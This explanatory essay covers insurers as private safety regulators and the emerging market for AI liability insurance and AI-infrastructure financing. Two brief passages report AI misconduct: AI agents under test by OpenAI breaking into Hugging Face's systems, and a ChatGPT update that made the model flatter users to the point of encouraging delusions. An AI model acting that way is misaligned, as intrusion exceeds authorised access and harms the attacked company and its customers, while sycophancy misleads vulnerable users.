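An insurer that covers harm to outsiders loses money when the harm happens, so, unlike a well-diversified investor, it has a reason to prevent the harm. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers already act as private regulators and sometimes do the job better than government. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that most of what insurers do about safety only offsets the carelessness that insurance encourages.

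### The insurer's tools

An insurer can inspect a building before covering it, refuse to cover it, or make cover conditional on repairs. It can also charge careful customers less. Suppose sprinklers cut a warehouse's expected fire losses by $3,000 a year, and the insurer takes $3,000 off the annual premium of any warehouse that has them. An owner who can install and maintain sprinklers for $2,000 a year will do so, but one whose old building raises the cost to $5,000 will not. A law would normally require sprinklers in both buildings or in neither.

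In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue count this flexibility as an advantage of insurance. But it works only if the insurer pays for all the harm. If the sprinklers would also save the neighbours $4,000 a year in uninsured losses, the second building ought to have them too, but the discount is too small to get its owner to install them.

Insurers also pay for research that no single customer would buy. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crash-tests new cars, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. After an accident, an insurer investigates the claim and can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. Checking only the customers who claim costs much less than checking everyone, and the risk of being refused encourages the others to answer truthfully. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation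 by Liability Insurance* lists seven kinds of regulatory activity by insurers, including how they write contracts and deal with public regulators.

Insurers have a reason to reduce risk, even though risk is why people buy insurance. Once a customer has paid the premium, every loss that does not happen adds to the insurer's profit. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its premiums and win customers from competitors. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency does not pay for the accidents it fails to prevent.

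### Counting the carelessness that insurance causes

Suppose an uninsured company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, so the expected harm is $1 million. After it buys insurance it takes less care, and the chance rises to 3%. If the insurer's inspections then cut the chance in half, the expected harm falls to $750,000 and insurance has made the public safer. If the inspections cut the chance by only a tenth, the expected harm is $1.35 million. The insurer could still truthfully say its inspections prevented accidents, but the public would have been safer if the company had never bought insurance.

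Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers' efforts usually resemble the second case. They also object to counting retentions as a safety tool, because a customer who bears the first part of a loss is uninsured for that part. Trout concedes this but notes that even a small retention can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour.

Competition weakens an insurer's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market could spend $1 million on research that would reduce the whole market's claims by $5 million. It would save only $500,000 and lose money on the project, while its competitors would save $4.5 million without contributing. An insurer with the whole market would save the full $5 million, so it would do the research.

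Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's research on insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating workers better.

### Boilers and electrical wiring

Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century factories. In 1866 a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance and regular inspections together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their insurance.

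Inspection suits risks like boiler explosions. Suppose a boiler has a 1% yearly chance of an explosion that costs the insurer $20,000, and a $50 inspection halves that chance. The inspection saves the insurer an average of $100 in claims that year, twice what it costs. An insurer that covers thousands of boilers also soon learns which defects lead to explosions.

It is much harder to show how many explosions Hartford prevented. Even if the boilers it insured exploded less often than others, part of the difference would come from its refusal to insure dangerous ones. Several hundred boilers a year still exploded across the country in the early 1900s, although there were far more boilers by then. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced compulsory rules for boiler construction two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical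 Engineers published a national code in 1915. Explosions became much rarer in the following decades, but inspections, regulation and better steel all contributed, and factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors.

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new fire hazard from electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. The laboratory tested wires, switches and other equipment, and manufacturers could advertise that their products had passed. In 1896, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. CSIS explains that these codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, but insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Neglecting inspections can therefore raise residents' premiums.

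This system spread the insurers' standards to people who had never bought a policy, which makes its effect on fires hard to measure. Buildings that met the new codes were also newer and had better materials. Testing almost certainly prevented some fires, but there was no similar country without such testing to compare against.

### Learning from anaesthesia lawsuits

In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read malpractice insurers' files on finished cases to find out what had gone wrong. One hospital might see a serious anaesthetic accident only once in several years, but the combined files contained enough to reveal patterns. Many of the worst injuries happened because the patient was not getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. The reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented most of these.

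Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cut deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from about one in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. But the size of the fall is in doubt, because in 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse reviewed the evidence and put the rate at about one in 13,000.

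The project also doesn't deserve all the credit. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings. Hospitals were already buying pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure the oxygen in the blood. Danish researchers later randomly assigned about 20,800 surgical patients to be monitored with or without one. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups of patients had similar rates of death and serious complications. This does not prove that oximeters are useless, because at Lagasse's rate anaesthesia would kill only one or two of that many patients.

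The insurers contributed most by letting outside doctors read their files. The project did not need them to predict which anaesthetist would have the next accident or to base each one's premium on their habits.

### Inspecting nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells reactor owners their liability cover, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. Their findings go into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. According to Trout, this factor tends to match the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, which suggests that the inspectors are measuring actual safety.

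That agreement does not show that the surcharge makes anyone more careful. A 20% surcharge on the average premium for a one-reactor site would cost about $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in more than four times that in a day. The surcharge alone gives a plant's managers little reason to fix a fault, though an inspector's report may still persuade them to.

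Insurance pools already covered Three Mile Island when the accident happened there in 1979. Reactor owners responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants. An owner must belong to INPO to buy cover from NEIL, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

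INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant if that fails. In one case INPO passed damaging information about a plant owner to the commission, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's 1996 history *Hostages of Each Other*, considers INPO an unusually effective example of an industry policing itself.

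Retrospective premiums had already given plant owners a financial reason to police one another, but the owners did not create INPO or the mutual until the accident at Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry's reputation. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence that embarrassed both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

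American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades, and unplanned shutdowns fell sharply. But the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience, so we cannot tell from the improvement alone how much NEIL or INPO contributed.

### Cyber insurance

In a 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a discouraging lesson for AI from cyber insurance. Insurers competing on price didn't want to lose customers by requiring rigorous inspections, so they relied heavily on questionnaires. When a company reported using a safeguard, insurers learned little about whether every employee used it or whether it worked. They set premiums largely by the customer's size and industry, which were easy to verify, so a company that improved its security might see little change in its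 premium.

Many policies also reimbursed ransoms. Suppose criminals lock a company's computers and demand $1 million, and rebuilding the systems would cost $5 million. An insurer that would cover either expense saves $4 million by paying the ransom. But the money helps the criminals attack other companies, most of which buy their insurance elsewhere. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that such payments finance more frequent and sophisticated attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. They suspect that insurers may even take steps to increase risk, though Trout notes that other scholars dispute this.

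Paying ransoms does not always have this effect. Kidnap insurance creates the same temptation, but a small group of underwriters at Lloyd's dominates that market. An underwriter who pays too much raises future ransoms for the whole group, so its members have an interest in restraining one another. According to research that Trout cites, this concentration keeps the problem under control.

Insurers' handling of cyberattacks has also made it harder to learn from them. After an attack, the insurer often provides a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. Attorney-client privilege can then cover the investigators' findings, so that people suing the company cannot obtain them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) that lawyers restricted what investigators wrote down and whom they told. As a result, the insurer and the staff who have to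 prevent the next attack may never learn how the attackers got in. Safety researchers in anaesthesia were able to study insurers' files on old lawsuits, but after a cyberattack the fear of a lawsuit can prevent anyone from creating such a file.

Cyber insurers have had some effect on security. They often refuse to cover a company that does not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. CSIS says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but also that the market never developed the means of verification underwriters needed to control risk. These claims are hard to reconcile, but both may be partly true, because an insurer can make its customers buy a safeguard without being able to check how well they use it.

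### What decides whether insurance reduces harm

Trout's framework for explaining these differences starts with how far uninsured companies' precautions fall short of what would be best for society. A company may take too little care because it could not pay for the harm, because its competitors would copy its safety research, because it expects a government rescue, or because its managers ignore rare dangers. If none of these problems exists, insurance cannot improve the company's precautions and can only add moral hazard.

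Insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. To judge this, Trout looks at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market.

| | Factory boilers | Nuclear plants | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Factories with a machine to inspect | A few large companies | Companies of every size |
| Risk | Physical faults that recur | Very large, rare accidents | Attackers who change their methods |
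| Insurer | A specialist | A specialist pool and a mutual | Mostly general insurers |
| Market | One leading company | One pool and one mutual | Many competitors |

An insurer can afford to send engineers to a customer with a $500 million policy, but not to thousands of small businesses. Specialist insurers know more about the technology, and a mutual is owned by its customers, who keep the savings from fewer accidents. An insurer with few competitors also keeps more of the benefit from its research.

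An insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by making fault harder to prove, which helps explain the secrecy after cyberattacks. It may also prefer to keep the industry's safety standards low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. Under strict liability, which American law comes close to imposing for severe nuclear accidents, hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful, so preventing the accident becomes a better investment.

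The framework fits the boiler case less well than the table suggests. Trout expects insurance to do the most good against rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because owners and customers already have reasons to prevent smaller accidents. But boiler explosions were common and destroyed the owners' factories. Electrical fires and anaesthetic accidents also happened often enough for people to study them. Insurers have the least experience with rare accidents, where they may have the most room to improve safety.

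American Nuclear Insurers is a specialist with no direct competitor, yet inspections by the nuclear insurance pools did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout suggests that NEIL has done better because it is a mutual, and notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. But NEIL also covers the owners' own property, where much more of their money is at stake, and it uses INPO's inspections. Hartford also belonged to shareholders rather than its customers.

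In Trout's framework, competition can push insurers either to offer better safety advice or to cut prices and skip inspections. After the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices and became stricter about security, even though they were still competing. Trout does not try to measure how strong each influence is, so the framework is more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting the result.

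### Evidence that separates cause from coincidence

The best evidence comes from places where insurance changed and little else did. Trout cites research by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) on petrol stations' underground fuel tanks. Michigan's state fund, which charged every tank owner the same fee, stopped covering leaks, so owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Illinois kept its fund. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to Illinois, a reduction of about 3,000 over eight years. Because the study compares two kinds of insurance, it shows that pricing by risk led to fewer leaks than a flat fee, but not that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones.

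Studies have found that insurance can make drivers either safer or less safe. In one, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that when American states made car insurance compulsory, more people bought it and traffic deaths rose. Research on small, frequent industrial pollution releases has found that insurance sometimes made companies more careless and at best improved matters slightly.

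These researchers could compare thousands of leaks or crashes. Nobody can do the same for reactors, because Three Mile Island is the only American reactor accident that has led to large claims from the public.

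## What liability cover AI companies can buy

Most large companies that use AI have some insurance against the harm it causes, even though their policies rarely mention AI. In a Geneva Association (2025) survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies covered risks from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent cover", meaning cover under policies that don't mention AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers charged nothing extra for this cover, and most don't know how much of it they have provided.

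Insurers and policyholders can disagree about what the old policy wording means. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damage from accidents, and an insurer might deny that a chatbot's bad advice was an accident. Professional liability insurance pays for mistakes in skilled work, and an insurer might argue that a consultant who copied an AI's answer was not exercising professional judgment. The National Law Review predicts that some of the first disputes will be over professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors.

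In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, examines which insurance policies might pay out after such an attack.

| Who faces the cost | Policy that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company the agents attacked | Its own cyber policy | Few, since most pay for unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible |
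| The agents' operator, if someone sues it for a mistake | Its professional liability policy | The claimant must show that the operator did something wrong |
| The agents' operator, if strangers sue it | Its general liability policy | Unclear legal grounds, and new AI exclusions |
| The victim's customers | Their own cyber policies | They need cover for interruptions at a supplier |

A victim may have no claim against an operator that took reasonable care, in which case the victim's own insurer bears the loss. Many policies also exclude deliberate harm. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so an AI agent's apparently deliberate attack should not count as the operator's intentional act. It is not yet clear how insurers and courts will treat such attacks.

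### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes AI-related injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only that last category. CG 35 08 excludes injuries and property damage from cover for products and finished work.

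Suppose a shop's chatbot tells one customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, and falsely calls another customer a thief. A policy with the first exclusion would cover neither claim, while a policy with the second would still cover the poisoning.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition puts a chatbot that answers questions in the same category as an agent that takes actions. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, is considering more optional exclusions, including for AI agents.

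By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year, according to CSIS. But approval doesn't require an insurer to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has approval and says it has no current plans to use it. Far fewer insurers may therefore have excluded AI than have asked to.

CSIS also reproduces a chart, adapted from Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. Cover is available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. Many of the rest would have no cover even if AI weren't involved, since an employment policy, for instance, isn't meant to pay for patent infringement. CSIS is therefore misleading when it presents the chart as a picture of insurers' retreat. The Aon work behind the chart also dates from 2023, well before the new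 exclusions.

The wording of some exclusions is a better reason for concern. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose an accountant makes an arithmetic mistake in a report and then uses an AI tool to correct the report's grammar. The tool didn't cause the mistake, but the insurer could still refuse to pay. Because an alleged use is enough, a client's lawyer could endanger the accountant's cover just by alleging in the lawsuit that the accountant used AI.

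In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He predicted that it would lead to more uncertainty and disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to use other insurers if theirs excluded AI. He accepted that AI agents create some new risks that the industry must learn to handle. Marsh has a commercial interest in broad cover that its clients will want to buy, but the accountant's case supports Studer's prediction about disputes. Insurers can reply that without an exclusion they might have to pay for losses their premiums didn't account for.

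### How cyber insurance went through this

Insurers sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. For years afterwards, companies also had "silent" cyber cover under older kinds of policy that neither expressly included nor excluded cyber losses. Merck's property insurers refused to pay its claim for the NotPetya cyberattack, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

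In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered its syndicates to state in every policy whether cyber losses were covered or excluded. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other kinds in stages over the next year and a half. Customers who lost cover this way could buy dedicated cyber policies, which insurers were already selling.

Standard exclusions for AI arrived about three years after the release of ChatGPT, while the market for dedicated policies was still tiny. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the British regulator to set a date for ending silent AI cover too. Insurers and customers would then know whether their policies covered AI losses, but if the date came soon, many customers would be left with no cover and few places to buy it.

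### What the new policies pay for

A few insurers and start-ups now sell policies written specifically for AI.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Who bears the losses | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model fails or does worse than its maker promised | Munich Re | $50m |
| Armilla | Wrong outputs, poor performance or an agent's actions, without a cyberattack | Lloyd's syndicates | $25m or more |
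| Testudo | Outsiders sue over something a generative AI system produced | Atrium, QBE and Apollo | $9.25m |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | An AI agent's errors, data leaks or copyright infringement | Insurers at Lloyd's | $50m |

Munich Re has sold its cover since 2018, according to Carrier Management (2025). Suppose a software company guarantees that its program will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and a bank that uses it faces $100 million of attempted fraud in a year. If the program catches only 90%, the bank loses an extra $5 million. The software company owes the bank that money under its guarantee, and Munich Re pays. Nobody has to prove that the software company was careless, because the payment depends on the measured share of fraud the program caught.

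Armilla began with similar guarantees in 2023 and later moved into liability insurance. *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI* (Mixides, 2026) describes a package that joins Armilla's AI policy to a cyber policy from the insurer Chaucer with a $10 million limit. The cyber policy pays if hackers steal customer records, and the AI policy pays if an AI agent quotes the wrong prices without any attack. If hackers cause the agent to quote the wrong prices, the two policies split the loss by rules the parties agreed in advance. Because the policies have separate limits, a large AI loss can't use up the customer's cyber cover.

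Testudo's policy covers legal costs and damages that ordinary liability insurance may no longer pay, according to its backer Atrium. Testudo and Armilla don't bear the losses on the policies they sell, so the moral hazard of coverholders applies to both.

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies for companies that build their own generative AI. In China, the state-owned insurer PICC is testing a policy that covers AI services if their output infringes someone's copyright or damages their reputation. These extensions often have much lower limits than the main policy.

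The companies most interested in buying AI insurance may also be the riskiest to insure. In the Geneva Association's survey, interest was highest among companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, although heavy users also have more to insure. More than two-thirds of all respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, but the Geneva Association found this figure surprisingly high and advised readers to treat it with caution.

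### Tests in place of loss history

AI changes too quickly for past claims to be a good guide to risk, so the new insurers test each system before covering it. Munich Re, for example, sets its price using the model's measured error rate.

Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year. The insurer runs 10,000 realistic conversations and finds 20 serious errors, which implies about 2,000 a year. If one error in 200 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $15,000, the insurer can expect ten claims and $150,000 of losses a year. The test measures only the error rate, so the insurer has to estimate the share of errors that lead to claims and the average cost of a claim from judgment or from lawsuits over similar mistakes by people.

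Tests are much less informative about disasters. If the insurer sees no catastrophic error in its 10,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. For this agent, that could still mean about 300 catastrophic errors a year. Searching deliberately for dangerous behaviour finds more faults than sampling ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how often customers would run into them.

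The results also go out of date. AIUC, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, publishes a standard called AIUC-1 and revises it every quarter. To be certified, a company's agent has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. The standard covers the agent's security, safety and reliability, but sets no requirements for the companies that supply the agent's underlying model or cloud computing. AIUC helps decide what counts as safe and also sells the insurance. Trout, who works at AIUC, led the report that compares AIUC-1 with three rival standards, and the co-authors from outside the company took no position on which is best.

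### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the usual corporate policies, but they could lose far more than those policies cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged through Aon, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion of its own money to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The highest limits from the four specialist sellers add up to about $134 million, less than a tenth of that settlement.

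George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Brokers agree that there is too little capacity, though both he and they would gain from a larger market.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $2 billion lawsuit. The captive pays $500 million and the developer pays the other $1.5 billion, so the full $2 billion still comes from the developer's own money. A captive does set money aside in advance, but it brings in outside money only if reinsurers take on part of the risk. The two companies have also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements.

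Developers use their contracts to limit what they owe customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its competitors have similar terms. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a model whose mistakes cost it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to protect business customers against some infringement claims. The caps don't bind people who have no contract with the developer, so a stranger injured by the system can still sue for the full amount.

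In the filing for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its contractual protections and insurance might not be enough, as the International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. It added that the loss from a catastrophe might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of the insurance industry as a whole, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

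Companies list almost every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The finance professor Jay Ritter makes a similar point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but the insurance gap it describes is real.

The gap matters less for ordinary lawsuits. CBS News expected investors to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and a company worth that much can survive a $1.5 billion settlement without insurance. But a catastrophe could produce claims of hundreds of billions of dollars and destroy much of the company's market value at the same time. Some developers still buy policies far smaller than their possible losses, because the policies show regulators and investors that an outside insurer has examined the risk and staked its own money on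 its assessment.

### One defect, 5,000 policyholders

Another reason for insurers to keep AI limits low is that many of their customers depend on the same few models. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model behind ChatGPT agree with users so readily that it sometimes encouraged their delusions. The company reversed the update within days, but it had already affected users everywhere. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss so far from a weakness shared across AI systems.

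Suppose 5,000 businesses use customer-service agents built on one model. Ten insurers each cover 500 of these businesses and charge each one a premium of $20,000 a year. In a normal year, 2% of the businesses make a claim, and the average claim is $400,000. Each insurer collects $10 million and pays out $4 million, which is a healthy result.

Then the model's developer releases an update with a subtle defect, and all 5,000 agents begin promising refunds that their owners never authorised. Each business loses $400,000 before anyone notices. The losses total $2 billion, and each insurer faces $200 million of claims, or 20 years of premiums. Dividing the customers among ten insurers has not protected any insurer, because the defect affects every customer.

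Each of the ten insurers has also bought reinsurance from the same reinsurer to cover its losses above $20 million from any single event. Who pays depends on whether the defect counts as one event or thousands. If every claim is a separate event of $400,000, none reaches $20 million and the reinsurer owes nothing.

| Who pays | One event | 5,000 separate events | Policies exclude failures of the shared model |
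|---|---|---|---|
| The ten insurers | $0.2bn | $2bn | Nothing |
| The reinsurer | $1.8bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| The model's developer | Nothing | Nothing | $0.25bn |
| The 5,000 businesses | Nothing | Nothing | $1.75bn |

The last column assumes that each business pays the developer $50,000 a year and recovers the same amount under its contract. The other columns leave out the retentions in the businesses' own policies and anything the insurers might recover from the developer. After September 11, insurers and the World Trade Center's leaseholder disputed a similar question, whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify in advance when several losses count as a single event.

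Trout and colleagues think excluding failures of the underlying model is the most workable protection for now. But to use the exclusion, an insurer has to show that the model caused the loss, rather than, say, the instructions the business gave it. That may be impossible without detailed records of what the agent did.

Many businesses keep a second developer's model ready in case the first stops working. This helps with an outage, which everyone notices, but not with an agent that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. Insurers could also limit how many of one developer's customers they cover, but few insurers track which models their policyholders use.

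Claims can also accumulate without any technical fault. If an appeal court ruled that companies were strictly liable for their AI agents' mistakes, thousands of policies could become more expensive to honour on the same day. American liability insurance went through a crisis in the 1980s partly because courts had expanded liability in ways insurers had not expected.

### Whether AI is insurable

The Geneva Association scored generative AI on Berliner's nine criteria and found that the most serious problems were all in the actuarial group. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarizes the assessment, singles out the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what customers and insurers know. CSIS names the same three in one passage, but in another it replaces the average loss with the frequency of losses. The Geneva Association is less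 concerned about frequency because it expects enough AI failures in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

The Geneva Association calls its scoring subjective, and two of its three verdicts can be disputed. Insurers partly control their maximum loss, because they can reduce it by setting a low limit, which leaves the customer to bear more of the loss.

The average loss is hard to estimate because AI losses vary so widely. CSIS lists four, ranging from about 800 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The four don't share one cause, although CSIS attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. Anthropic's settlement was over copying books, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate executives. An insurer would price these as separate risks, and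 each would probably have a narrower range of losses than the combined list.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unfounded. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that policies naming AI will grow as cyber insurance did. A central part of their case is that courts and insurers should treat each kind of harm separately, so that difficulties with one, such as copyright, don't cast doubt on cover for another, such as physical injury.

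Their first point has weakened as insurers have gained permission to exclude AI. The comparison with cyber insurance is also less encouraging than they suggest. They describe a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, but Trout and colleagues put premiums at about $16 billion worldwide. Trout and colleagues also report that cyber policies cover only 28% of the cost of an insured company's average breach.

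Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about everyday claims. A chatbot's false statement or faulty AI-written code resembles mistakes that insurers have covered for decades, and some insurers are already competing to cover these AI errors. Anthropic's warning was about a catastrophe, which could be uninsurable even if the market for everyday claims flourished.

Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Limits would have to grow at least twentyfold in about four years, from $50 million today. Satellite insurers took 11 years to increase the maximum cover available for a single launch about sevenfold.

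## How the AI build-out is financed and insured

AI developers can buy little insurance against harming other people, but they have raised enormous sums to fund the AI build-out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, called hyperscalers for the size of their computing networks, planned capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune. Much of it was for data centers and chips.

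### Where the money comes from

Companies pay for some of the AI build-out with their own money. Meta (2026) reported a profit of $26.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The hyperscalers also sell bonds, and were on course to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of the year's investment-grade corporate bonds, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

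Private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market, is growing too. Morgan Stanley expects it to pay for about $700 billion of data-center spending from 2026 to 2028, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. The borrower is often a special-purpose company that owns a single site and rents it to a hyperscaler. By March 2026, Meta had signed $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun and had $238 billion of other commitments it could not cancel. Together, these equal about four years of Meta's profit at the first quarter's rate.

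Other companies borrow against the chips themselves. CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI companies, signed an $8.5 billion chip-backed loan in March 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, describes plans for another of about $4.5 billion, at 7% to 7.5% interest. Suppose a company borrows $9 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1.8 billion a year. If the chips lose 40% of their value each year, after two years they are worth $3.6 billion and the company still owes $5.4 billion. The lender relies on payments under the company's customer contracts to cover the $1.8 billion gap, and CoreWeave's customers have to pay only if it delivers the computing they contracted for.

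Suppliers also invest in their own customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Such investments can make sense for a supplier that knows its customer well. But they make demand harder to judge, because a chipmaker that invests $10 billion in a customer and receives it all back in orders reports $10 billion of sales without having gained any cash. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales to that customer.

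Customers sometimes support their suppliers as well. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of computing capacity over five years from a cloud provider, minus whatever the provider can sell to others.

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England warned that this financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this made problems in one place more likely to spread. It estimated the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that some private credit funds had become more selective about AI deals. The Bank did not forecast a crash. Companies in the Nasdaq index had lost more than $4 trillion of value in the previous week before partly recovering, and World Journal reports that other markets were little affected.

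### One data center taken apart

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows who bears the risk in these deals. Meta (2025) announced that funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture building it, and Meta would own 20%. The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. The bond manager PIMCO and other investors lend to Blue Owl's side. *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) puts the debt at $27.3 billion, due in 2049.

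Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Its first leases last four years and cost $12.3 billion in total, less than half the debt, but Meta can extend them to 20 years. To reassure lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee. If it leaves within the first 16 years, certain conditions are met, and the campus is then worth less than a set threshold, Meta pays the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee made lenders compete for the deal.

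In a simplified example that ignores Meta's 20% stake, Meta leaves when the threshold is $25 billion and the venture's owners still owe $24 billion.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | Nothing | $24bn | $6bn |
| $15bn | $10bn | $24bn | $1bn |
| $5bn | $20bn | $24bn | $1bn |
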